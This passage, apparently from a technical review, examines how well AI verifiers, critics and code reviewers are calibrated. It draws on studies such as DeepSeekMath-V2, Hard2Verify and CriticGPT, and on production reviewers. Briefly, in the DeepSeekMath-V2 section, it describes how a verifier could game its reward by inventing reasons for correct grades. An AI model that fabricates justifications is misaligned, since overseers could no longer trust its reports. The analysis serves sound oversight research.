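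Garg and colleagues preferred this reward because they thought squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. The proof above shows that squared error provides no incentive for that, though a training run may go wrong for other reasons. In the second stage of their own run, ratings instead bunched around 5, so they allowed longer answers and removed the hardest problems.

After training, the ratings of right and wrong solutions were much further apart. This is evidence of better discrimination, not better calibration, although the researchers call it calibration. The verifier also got better at detecting when both solutions had the same wrong answer, which voting can't do.

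### Learning from written critiques of confidence

*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback instead of the numerical reward. A solver model answers 2,000 questions and states its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference solution and critiques whether the confidence was too high or too low. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the solver to reproduce these critiques. In one example, the solver wrongly answers "no" with 50% confidence, and the critique recommends about 20%.

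| Solver | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Facts in one step | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Facts in several steps | 0.226 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Altered maths problems | 0.609 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Facts in one step | 0.326 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Facts in several steps | 0.261 | 0.176 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Altered maths problems | 0.480 | 0.432 |

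Zong and colleagues suggest that critiques help when there is a chain of reasoning to criticise, which fits the lack of improvement on one-step facts. But the distilled model's AUROC on maths rose only from 0.274 to 0.328, so it was still usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

One of the simpler methods in the comparison trained the solver to state 100% after right answers and 0% after wrong ones, but it helped little. Supervised training on these labels minimizes expected loss when the model's token probabilities are calibrated, but this doesn't calibrate the number the model writes. If 70% of similar answers are right, the model learns to write "100%" with probability 0.7, so its most likely report is complete certainty.

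Asking a solver to criticise its own confidence, with no training, worked even less well. It improved calibration slightly on maths but worsened it on factual questions.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the invention of issues

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier that names flaws as well as grading the work, so it is also a critic in the sense used here. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarises any issues, and gives a grade $s'$. If the expert's grade is $s$, the first version of the reward is

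$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided the response has the required format.

This reward does not depend on which issues the verifier reports. Suppose a proof omits a necessary case in step 6 and deserves a 0. A verifier that gives it a 0 for a nonexistent division by zero in step 2 still earns the full reward. Training can therefore make the grades more accurate while the verifier invents the reasons for them.

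The reward also uses absolute error, so it doesn't encourage the verifier to express doubt through its grade. If a proof has a 70% chance of being complete and a 30% chance of containing a fatal error, a grade of 1 earns 0.70 on average and a grade of 0.5 earns 0.50. Squared error would favour the 0.5, which would earn 0.75 on average, but that grade could then mean either uncertainty or minor errors. Absolute error is a reasonable choice for grading, but it doesn't make the grade a probability.

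### How meta-verification entered the reward

Shao and colleagues added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the issues reported in the verifier's analysis exist and whether they justify its grade. Mathematicians scored a set of these analyses, and the researchers used the scores to train a meta-verifier in the same way as the verifier. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported issues are false and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all are real, or if it reports none, as long as its wording is accurate and its grade matches its findings.

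The researchers then continued training the verifier with the product

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score. For a proof with a fatal error, the rewards are:

| Verifier's analysis | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No issues, grade 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An invented issue, grade 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
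| A real issue and an invented one, grade 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A real issue, grade 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the last factor, the bottom three analyses would all earn 1. The meta-verifier gives a perfect score to an analysis that reports no issues, even if the proof is plainly wrong (first row). Its score therefore can't be the whole reward, because only the grade penalises a missed error.

The product implies a confidence cut-off for some flags. If a proof deserves a score of 0.5, a verifier that reports no issues and scores it 1 earns a reward of 0.5. A verifier that reports one issue and scores the proof 0.5 earns 1 if the issue is real and 0 if it isn't. Reporting the issue therefore earns more on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be real, though the verifier never has to state that probability.

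With meta-verification in the reward, the average quality score of analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these scores, and its scores were also part of the reward. Some of the rise could therefore come from incorrect analyses that the meta-verifier scored highly. Only expert scores for the same analyses could rule this out.

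The score of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of the reported issues were real, because analyses with no issues count as perfect, and an analysis with one false issue out of ten gets the same 0.5 as one with nine false issues out of ten. Shao and colleagues report no calibrated probability for individual issues.

### Labels from repeated analyses and majority checks

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

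1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times.
2. For each analysis that reports issues, the model runs $m$ meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no attempt finds a legitimate issue, the proof gets a 1. All other proofs go to an expert or are discarded.

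This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

Repeating the analysis helps with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of finding an error, eight analyses have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, repetition won't reveal it. The procedure then labels the flawed proof as complete, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

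The share of the $m$ checks that confirm an issue would be a natural confidence score for it. This score is a form of sampling agreement, so it would need testing against expert findings before anyone treated six confirmations out of eight as a 75% chance that the issue is real.

### Independent errors and shared ones

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first critic. Suppose a critic raises 100 flags, and 70 are real. A second model confirms 90% of the real flags and 20% of the false ones, regardless of why the critic raised the false ones. It confirms 63 real flags and 6 false ones, so a confirmed flag has a 91% chance of being real. Of the 31 flags it rejects, 7 (23%) are real.

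Now suppose that 20 of the 30 false flags come from a misunderstanding that both models share, such as a wrong belief about a library function. The second model confirms all 20 of these and 2 of the other 10, for a total of 22 false flags. It still confirms 63 real ones, so a confirmed flag has a 74% chance of being real, which is only slightly higher than before the check.

More checks don't solve this. The table shows the share of confirmed flags that are real, if repeated checks differ only by chance:

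| | One check | Majority of nine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 91% | 99% |
| Shared misunderstanding | 74% | 78% |

If the critic and the second model share a misunderstanding, the same 20 false flags pass every time, so the share of confirmed flags that are real can't exceed 70 out of 90, or 78%. If a team tested the second model on a different critic's false flags and found that it confirmed 20% of them, the team would expect 91% of confirmed flags to be real, but only 74% would be. The test has to use false flags from the critic that the team will run.

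DeepSeek's final verifier carries out both the analyses and the meta-verifications, so the two checks are more likely to make the same mistakes. Shao and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Training on the experts' scores should have removed some common misunderstandings, but it can't correct a mistake that was absent from the scored examples.

Before special training, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found errors. In the final contest tests, which covered only 24 problems, every proof that experts judged complete had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and the model typically identified real gaps in its work on the unsolved problems.

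A different model may share fewer errors with the first, as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did on Mahmud's hardware designs. Training on checked outcomes may also help. Garg and colleagues built the Explanatory Verifier from Qwen3 8B and trained it on solutions from that same model, yet it learned to reject many wrong answers on which two solutions agreed.

### Evidence from running the code

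Running the code gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's understanding of it. For the `/safedir` flag, a script can create `/safedir-old/notes.txt` and try to open it with the function. If the file opens, the test confirms the flaw.

Suppose that tests reproduce the claimed failure for 60% of real flaws and, because a few tests are mistaken, for 1% of false ones. Of the same 100 flags, 42 real ones and 0.3 false ones would pass on average, so a reproduced flaw has a 99% chance of being real. Failure to reproduce a flaw is much weaker evidence, because a real flaw may need unusual timing, a large input or a particular machine to appear. The flags that don't pass would include 28 real ones and 29.7 false ones, so the chance that such a flag is real falls only from 70% to 49%.

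After the tests confirm many of the real flags, a second model could review the flags they didn't reproduce. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, the model's confirmation would raise the chance that a flag is real from 49% to 81%, and its rejection would lower it to 11%.

For a test to have an advantage, its expected result has to come from the specification or from somebody who knows what the program should do. CriticGPT wrongly flagged the `/safedir` function for opening files only for reading. If a model with the same misunderstanding wrote a test that required write access, the test would fail and appear to confirm the flag.

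Proofs have a partial equivalent in proof assistants such as Lean, which, as Shao and colleagues note, guarantee that a proof is correct once it compiles. But someone must first write the proof in a formal language, and although a formal version that compiles shows that the theorem is true, the original proof may still omit the step that a critic flagged. A counterexample is more like a failing test. If a critic claims that an inequality in step 4 is false and gives a value of $x$ that breaks it, a short calculation can show whether the critic is right.

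## Tests on harder and unfamiliar work

Researchers usually fit a correction on one set of items and test it on similar ones. A team that then uses the critic on its own work may face items that differ in four ways:

- harder items: the underlying problem is more difficult to solve;
- a different base rate: flaws are more common or less common;
- a stronger author: the flaws that remain are subtler;
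- a new domain or language: the critic moves from Python to Rust, say, or from algebra to geometry.

Only a change in the base rate has a simple remedy, the odds correction, that needs no newly labelled flags. The table uses a hypothetical critic to show why. On the critic's original test, half of the items are flawed, and it flags 90% of the flawed items and 10% of the correct ones. Each later row changes one thing, and the last two follow patterns that researchers have found in verifiers.

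| | Flawed items flagged | Correct items flagged | Flagged items that are flawed | Unflagged items that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Base rate falls to 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Harder items | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Subtler flaws | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

The new base rate divides the odds of a flaw by 9 for both flagged and unflagged items, so multiplying the odds by a single factor corrects every score. Subtler flaws divide the odds by 3 for flagged items but multiply them by 7 for unflagged ones. No single factor corrects both, and knowing the base rate isn't enough to work out either change.

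In a new domain, both rates can rise or fall, and the scores may rank flaws less well. A team with labels from the new work can refit a Platt curve, but this won't fix a poor ranking. Without labels, it is hard to guess even whether the critic's confidence is too high or too low. Meta's probes, for example, had the lowest calibration error on one unseen benchmark and were too cautious on another.

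Harder work doesn't always make flags less reliable, because the changes tend to happen together and can partly cancel out. Authors make more mistakes on harder problems, so the base rate of flaws usually rises. If it rose to 80% while the invented critic's false alarms tripled, 92% of flagged items would be flawed, slightly more than on the original test.

### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

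Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for stated confidence on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, but the direction of the error depended on the questions. These are averages over the 11 models for four of the sets:

| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
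|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams (SciQ) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 84% | 59% | +25 |

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and they have found it in people since the 1970s. Difficulty doesn't fully explain it here. The models were about equally accurate on the science questions and the reading passages, but their confidence differed by 9 points, so a new kind of question can shift confidence by itself. Difficulty also depends on the model. Four solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%.

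One of the other two sets resembles a verifier's task. Each model saw a question with an answer, which the prompt presented as the model's own, and stated the probability that the answer was right. About 52% of the answers were right, but average confidence across the models was 69%. The models' individual averages ranged from 54% for OpenAI's o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted nearly every answer.

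Michael and colleagues used the last set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model reads a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability. For a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%.

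A model can show this pattern without any special tendency to exaggerate on hard questions. Suppose that confidence $c$ follows accuracy $a$ along a straight line, $c = c_0 + ka$. Then

$$c - a = c_0 - (1-k)a.$$

If $k$ is less than 1, overconfidence grows as accuracy falls, and for some values of $c_0$ the model is underconfident on easy questions. A model that always states the same confidence has $k = 0$. Between the two LifeEval margins, confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, so $k$ was about 0.56. On the line through those two points, confidence is too high wherever accuracy is below about 66%.

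The models differed greatly in how much their confidence changed with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, which corresponds to $1-k$. The value was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed, and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in half of o3's responses and over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found such signs in only one response from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose value was still only 0.18, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

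Adjusting confidence to difficulty is probably easier in LifeEval than in reviewing. Each LifeEval question states the margin, so a model can see that guessing within 1 year is harder than guessing within 20. A program with a subtle bug may look just like an easy one, so a critic may not notice the difficulty and lower its confidence.

### Process reward models and the chance of success

A process reward model reads a partial solution, usually to a maths problem, and scores each step. Researchers often treat the score as the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the right answer. This differs from the probability that the step is correct. A weak model might have a 2% chance of solving a contest problem even after a perfect first step, but that doesn't make the step 98% likely to be wrong. A step with an arithmetic slip can also have a good chance of leading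 to the right answer if the model usually notices the slip later. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Hard2Verify*, that these models measure whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

The scores are still useful here because researchers have tested their calibration on both familiar and harder problems. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong small open scorer, on solutions from six language models. To estimate the true chance of success, they cut each solution off after every step, had the language model finish it several times, and counted the right answers. The scores were too high on average, especially for weak models and for problems from the AIME contest. The scorer's input doesn't identify the model that will continue the solution, so the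 scores can't be adjusted for a weak one.

Park and colleagues corrected the scores with quantile regression, using solutions to 500 training problems from MATH, the collection that also supplied the easier test, MATH500. They replaced the scorer's last layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the chance of success, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If the observed chance is $p$ and the prediction for quantile $\beta$ is $r$, the loss is

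$$\beta \max(0,\, p-r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\, r-p).$$

For the 10th percentile, the penalty is 0.18 for a prediction that is 0.2 too high and 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. The best prediction is therefore low enough that the true chance falls below it only a tenth of the time.

A cautious estimate matters when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to try. If each attempt has probability $p$ of being right, the system needs about $\ln 0.01 / \ln(1-p)$ independent attempts for a 99% chance of at least one right answer. That is 7 attempts if $p = 0.5$ and 90 if $p = 0.05$. With uncorrected scores, Park and colleagues' system made about one attempt per problem on MATH500. For one small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the corrected scores raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.7%, with an average of about 20 attempts per problem.

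Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning typically failed on AIME. They use only the score, so they adjust a 0.8 on a contest problem the same way as a 0.8 on an easy one. The new layer uses the scorer's internal activations, which can indicate the kind of problem and how far the solution has progressed. Local Platt scaling has the same advantage over a single curve.

### A second correction and its failures

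In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) tried a different correction based on optimal transport, a method for turning one probability distribution into another with the least total movement. Their network learns to map the raw scores onto the observed chances of success, given the scorer's activations. The map can't decrease, so a higher percentile never gets a lower value, as it can when quantile regression fits each percentile separately. It also gives any percentile without retraining.

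The table gives the ECE for three of the six language models. The first two columns of figures come from Park and colleagues, and the last three from the newer paper, which repeated the test with its own version of quantile regression.

| Model and test | Raw, 2025 | Quantile regression, 2025 | Raw, 2026 | Quantile regression, 2026 | Optimal transport, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
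| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| R1-Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AIME | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| R1-Qwen 7B, AIME | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The two papers report different results for quantile regression on AIME. They also report different errors for the raw, uncorrected scores, so their tests must have differed in some other way. The newer results therefore don't show that optimal transport would beat the original version of quantile regression. Its MATH500 figures also include problems that the researchers used for fitting, so they look better than they would on new problems.

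The 0.004 for Llama 3.2 1B is near-perfect, but the model solved only 0.4% of its AIME attempts, so scoring every step zero would have given about the same error. For the stronger R1-Qwen 7B, even optimal transport left an average error of 42 points on AIME. For the other model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, optimal transport had a slightly higher (worse) Brier score than quantile regression.

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald identify three causes of failure. The correction can't recover information if the original scorer ranks steps badly. It is sensitive to differences between the fitting problems and the test problems. And its labels come from a limited number of attempts, which makes small chances hard to estimate. If the true chance of success is 2%, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time, giving a label of zero.

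### Harder problems and stronger authors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a verifier detects an error, which process reward models don't show. They tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, and each model both wrote solutions and verified them. The problems covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model made 64 attempts at a problem, which counted as hard if few of the models' attempts solved it. Verifiers wrote out their reasoning before judging a solution correct or incorrect.

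On harder problems, verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions, while their detection of wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found a likely reason for the extra rejections in the verifiers' written reasoning. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that makes a mistake may reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

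Wrong solutions were harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, whereas a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared the solution-writing models only on problems that all of them had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems.

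If Qwen2.5 72B's rejections of Llama's solutions were right 90% of the time, a fourfold drop in detection, with the base rate and false-alarm rate unchanged, would reduce that to 69%. Verifiers also accepted more of the correct solutions by strong authors, which would offset part of that reduction. But strong authors make fewer mistakes, which would lower the figure again. A team therefore can't reuse a score it calibrated on a weak author's work for a strong author's, even if the domain and the verifier are the same.

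A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, accuracy barely improved as verifiers got better at solving problems themselves, and in maths it levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. This result comes from models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o, so it may not hold for newer verifiers. The labels are also crude. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, so rejecting it for bad reasoning would have counted as a false alarm.

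### Expert labels for each step

Pandit and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts judge every step. Their benchmark, Hard2Verify, contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended answer. The experts spent more than 500 hours on the solutions and found errors in 780 of the 1,860 steps.

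Some of the errors were subtle. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. The experts caught this, but the verifier Seed-OSS 36B accepted the step.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers and found that the weaker ones passed nearly every step. The published rates imply that the flags these weaker verifiers did raise were reliable. The first column below gives the share of wrong steps that each verifier flagged, and the other columns are calculated from its acceptance and detection rates.

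| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Flagged steps that are wrong | Rejected solutions that are flawed | Rejected solutions whose first flag matches the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 91% | 96% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 83% | 95% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 89% | 96% | 62% |
| o4-mini | 52% | 94% | 99% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 93% | 99% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 85% | 97% | 30% |
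| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 82% | 96% | 22% |

Llama 3.3 70B missed nine tenths of the wrong steps, but 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, so 80% confidence in each flag would have been close to calibrated. Its approval was almost uninformative, since 40% of the steps it passed were wrong, compared with 42% of all steps. Of the steps GPT-5 passed, 14% were wrong. Qwen2.5 7B was also a weak verifier, and its flags were much less precise than Llama's. Only 38% of the steps it flagged were wrong, a smaller share than if it had flagged steps at random.

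The last two columns measure different events, as in the `/safedir` example. If GPT-5 had stated 90% confidence each time it rejected a solution, that figure would be slightly too low as the probability that the solution is flawed, but about 20 points too high as the probability that its first flag is on the first wrong step. The figures for flawed solutions are high in large part because the base rate is high. Experts found an error in 158 of the 200 solutions, so rejecting every solution would have been right 79% of the time.

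The scoring rule probably makes the step flags look better than a reader would find them. Any step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong, even if its own logic is sound. If a proof goes wrong in step 3 and the next five steps depend on it, a verifier that flags all six gets six successes for finding one mistake, while one that flags only step 3 gets one success and five misses. Scoring only whether the verifier finds the first wrong step avoids counting the same mistake repeatedly, but the verifier can still flag the right step and explain the error incorrectly.

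If only 5% of steps were wrong and GPT-5's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 42% of its flags would be on wrong steps instead of 91%. Its detection rate would probably also fall if the remaining errors were subtler. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all detected errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote them.

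The same verifiers scored very differently on an earlier benchmark, ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 for locating the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger authors and more proofs, so this comparison can't show which of these changes lowered the score.

Neither Pandit and colleagues nor Zhou, Xu and colleagues asked the verifiers for their confidence. Their results show what a verifier's average confidence should be under those conditions, but not whether it would match that figure or whether confidence would be lower for false flags than for real ones. The verifiers all date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be used to set a newer critic's confidence scores.

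### How strict the verifier is

How readily a verifier rejects work also affects how strongly its flags indicate a real flaw. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish under-critical verifiers, which accept flawed solutions, from over-critical ones, which reject correct solutions. They call such verifiers "poorly calibrated", but they measured verdicts, not probabilities.

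They found that a verifier's tendency to accept or reject a step shows up in its activations at the paragraph break before it discusses that step. To make Qwen3 8B stricter, they collected cases where it caught an error in some runs and missed it in others. They took the average activations before the catches, subtracted the average before the misses, and added the difference at each paragraph break as the model reviewed new solutions. In one case, the original verifier accepted the simplification of $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$. The stricter version found the error and gave the right result, $x + 59$.

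Making the verifier stricter removed up to a third of the under-critical mistakes on one set of maths problems, and making it more lenient removed up to 57% of the over-critical ones, but each change tended to increase the other kind of mistake. These changes affected the written analysis as well as the verdict, which suggests that the analysis partly follows from an inclination the model already has. Confidence stated after the analysis may therefore reflect that inclination more than the evidence in the text.

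A stricter prompt can have a similar drawback. With such a prompt on Hard2Verify, Qwen3 8B located the first error in 18.0% of flawed solutions, up from 12.8%, but it also rejected 21.4% of correct solutions, up from 6.0%. The number of first errors it located for every correct solution it rejected fell from about eight to about three. As with Jin and Chen's prompts, a correction fitted to one prompt wouldn't suit the other.

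A majority vote over eight runs with the stricter prompt reduced false rejections to 7.9% but left detection at 18.8%. Repeated runs removed many false rejections, unlike in Mahmud's hardware test, but did little to find the errors that the verifier usually missed.

To reduce both kinds of mistake, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether a solution is correct and used the estimate to decide whether to make the verifier stricter or more lenient. They left activations unchanged if these already pointed in the chosen direction. With FARE-20B, a model trained for verification, this raised the share of first errors located on Hard2Verify from 28.5% to 37.3% and reduced false rejections from 23.8% to 19.0%. Changing the cut-off would normally improve one rate at the expense of the other, but the probe supplied extra information about each solution.

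## Evidence from code reviewers in use

An AI code reviewer in everyday use may encounter a new programming language, a more capable author and rarer bugs all at once. Benchmarks can't show how well calibrated its confidence scores remain under those conditions, so the evidence has to come from the companies that run such reviewers. So far, they have mostly published data on how programmers responded to the comments, and little on how often high-confidence comments were right.

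### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported on OpenAI's Codex reviewer, which comments on pull requests (code changes submitted for review before they join the shared code). By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, in addition to OpenAI's own. Trębacz and colleagues chose precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) over recall (the share of real flaws that are reported), because programmers bypass a tool that is too noisy.

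Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues found that the rate was 53% for pull requests that people wrote and 46% for those that Codex wrote entirely. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive. None of these figures measures calibration, because OpenAI didn't publish confidence scores to compare them with.

Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer with different amounts of computation and report that extra computation "mostly improves calibration and reduces false alarms". They publish no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram to support this, and their graphs for this experiment show only recall.

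The test set couldn't have shown calibration because it contained only issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. Any flag that matched one of these issues was real, and any other flag had no label. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether new findings are correct. By "calibration" they may mean a better balance between commenting and staying silent, rather than a match between confidence and how often flags are real.

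In a separate test, people judged several models' comments on recent changes to open-source projects. The reviewer OpenAI trained for the task made fewer incorrect comments than GPT-5 did when it saw only the changed code. A calibration test needs judgments like these, plus a confidence score for each comment.

Developers can also instruct the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, or as many findings as possible. Like the setting in CriticGPT's search, this instruction affects the comments as a whole and doesn't give each one a probability.

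### Why a code change is a biased label

It is tempting to treat the 52.7% as an estimate of precision. But authors sometimes ignore real flaws and sometimes change their code after a false flag. Let $b$ be the share of real flags that lead to a change and $a$ the share of false flags that do. The earlier formula for imperfect labels then gives the precision as $(0.527 - a)/(b - a)$. Neither rate is known, and the answer depends heavily on both:

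| Real flags acted on ($b$) | False flags acted on ($a$) | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 85% |
| 90% | 20% | 47% |
| 90% | 40% | 25% |

The difference between 53% and 46% is just as hard to interpret. In the first row, the reviewer could be equally precise on both kinds of pull request if authors acted on 60% of the real flags in human-written code and 52% of those in Codex-written code.

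A developer may leave a real flaw unfixed because it isn't worth fixing, because they put off the repair, or because they never read the comment. *CodeReviewBench*, which also scores review tools by whether developers act on their suggestions, covers about 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. More than half showed no human activity after the review. The researchers exclude those from the scores because they can't tell whether the developer rejected the comment or never saw it.

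Authors could also change their code in response to a mistaken flag. If an author had given the `/safedir` function write access to satisfy CriticGPT's mistaken objection, the program would have become less safe, but the change would have counted as evidence of a real flaw. Many OpenAI authors use Codex to make the changes, which takes so little effort that some may not check whether the flag is right.

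Some measures don't require a deliberate response. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a rule that treats a concern as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. In one example, a function should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The code's author reformats the line, so the rule counts the concern as resolved, although the function still accepts −3. Across artificial revision histories of small Python programs, the rule counted a concern as resolved in 72.9% of the states in which it was still present. The histories were built to expose such failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how common they are in practice. The same rule would also count a false flag as accepted whenever somebody happened to edit the line.

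A comment may also contain several flags or none. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) collected 5,652 review comments and found that some only praised or summarised the code, while others raised several issues. If a code author fixes one of three reported flaws, a single label for the comment is wrong for at least one flag unless the other two flaws are also real.

For *CodeReviewBench*, experts judged 150 comments without seeing how the developers had responded, and found that 60.7% identified real issues. Across 11 tools, the share of comments that experts judged to identify real issues had a rank correlation of 0.69 with precision based on developers' actions. Developers' actions therefore give some indication of which tools are more precise. However, some of the researchers work for companies that sell such tools. The correlation across tools also doesn't show that a developer's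 action reliably indicates whether a single flag is real, and the experts judged only comments that the tools had posted.

### The confidence score in Anthropic's plugin

Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin for Claude Code, its programming assistant, gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. Five reviewers first examine the pull request in parallel. One checks it against the project's written instructions, one looks for bugs, and the others use the code's history, comments on earlier pull requests, and comments in the code itself. Anthropic claims that filtering findings by score dramatically reduces false positives, but gives no measurements on the plugin's page.

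Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill code-review*, a third-party copy of the plugin, includes the instructions for scoring, though they may differ from Anthropic's current version. A separate model, Claude Haiku, receives the pull request and one finding, and scores it by this scale:

| Score | Whether the flaw is real | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | False, or real but older than the pull request | None |
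| 25 | Possibly real, but not verified | If about style, not in the project's instructions |
| 50 | Verified as real | Minor, or rare in practice |
| 75 | Very likely real after a second check | Important and will occur in practice, or named in the project's instructions |
| 100 | Definitely real | Will occur frequently |

A score of 50 on this scale means the scorer has verified the flaw but considers it minor or rare, so the chance that the flaw is real may be close to 100%, not 50%. A bug that the pull request didn't introduce gets 0 even if the scorer is certain that it exists. The instructions list real issues on unmodified lines among their examples of false positives.

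The share of real flaws might not rise with the score. Suppose 40 of 100 findings scored 0 are real bugs from before the pull request, while only 30 of 100 scored 25 are real. Platt scaling with a positive slope would wrongly give the findings scored 25 a higher probability than those scored 0. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both 35%. Histogram binning could estimate both shares correctly, but it would give an old bug and an invented one the same probability if both had scored 0.

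The cut-off of 80 has a similar problem. If the scorer uses only the five levels in the instructions, the plugin posts only findings that score 100 and hides those at 75, the level for an important flaw that is very likely real. The scorer may also choose a number such as 85, which the instructions don't define. A rare bug that corrupts payments might score 50 and stay hidden, although the earlier formula would justify showing it even at a 5% chance of being real.

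Combining these judgments may be reasonable for deciding what to post. A team could calibrate the combined score against whether an expert would want to see the finding. To estimate the probability that a flaw is real, however, the scorer should first judge only that, then separately rate the flaw's severity and frequency and judge whether the pull request introduced it.

### Anthropic's managed service

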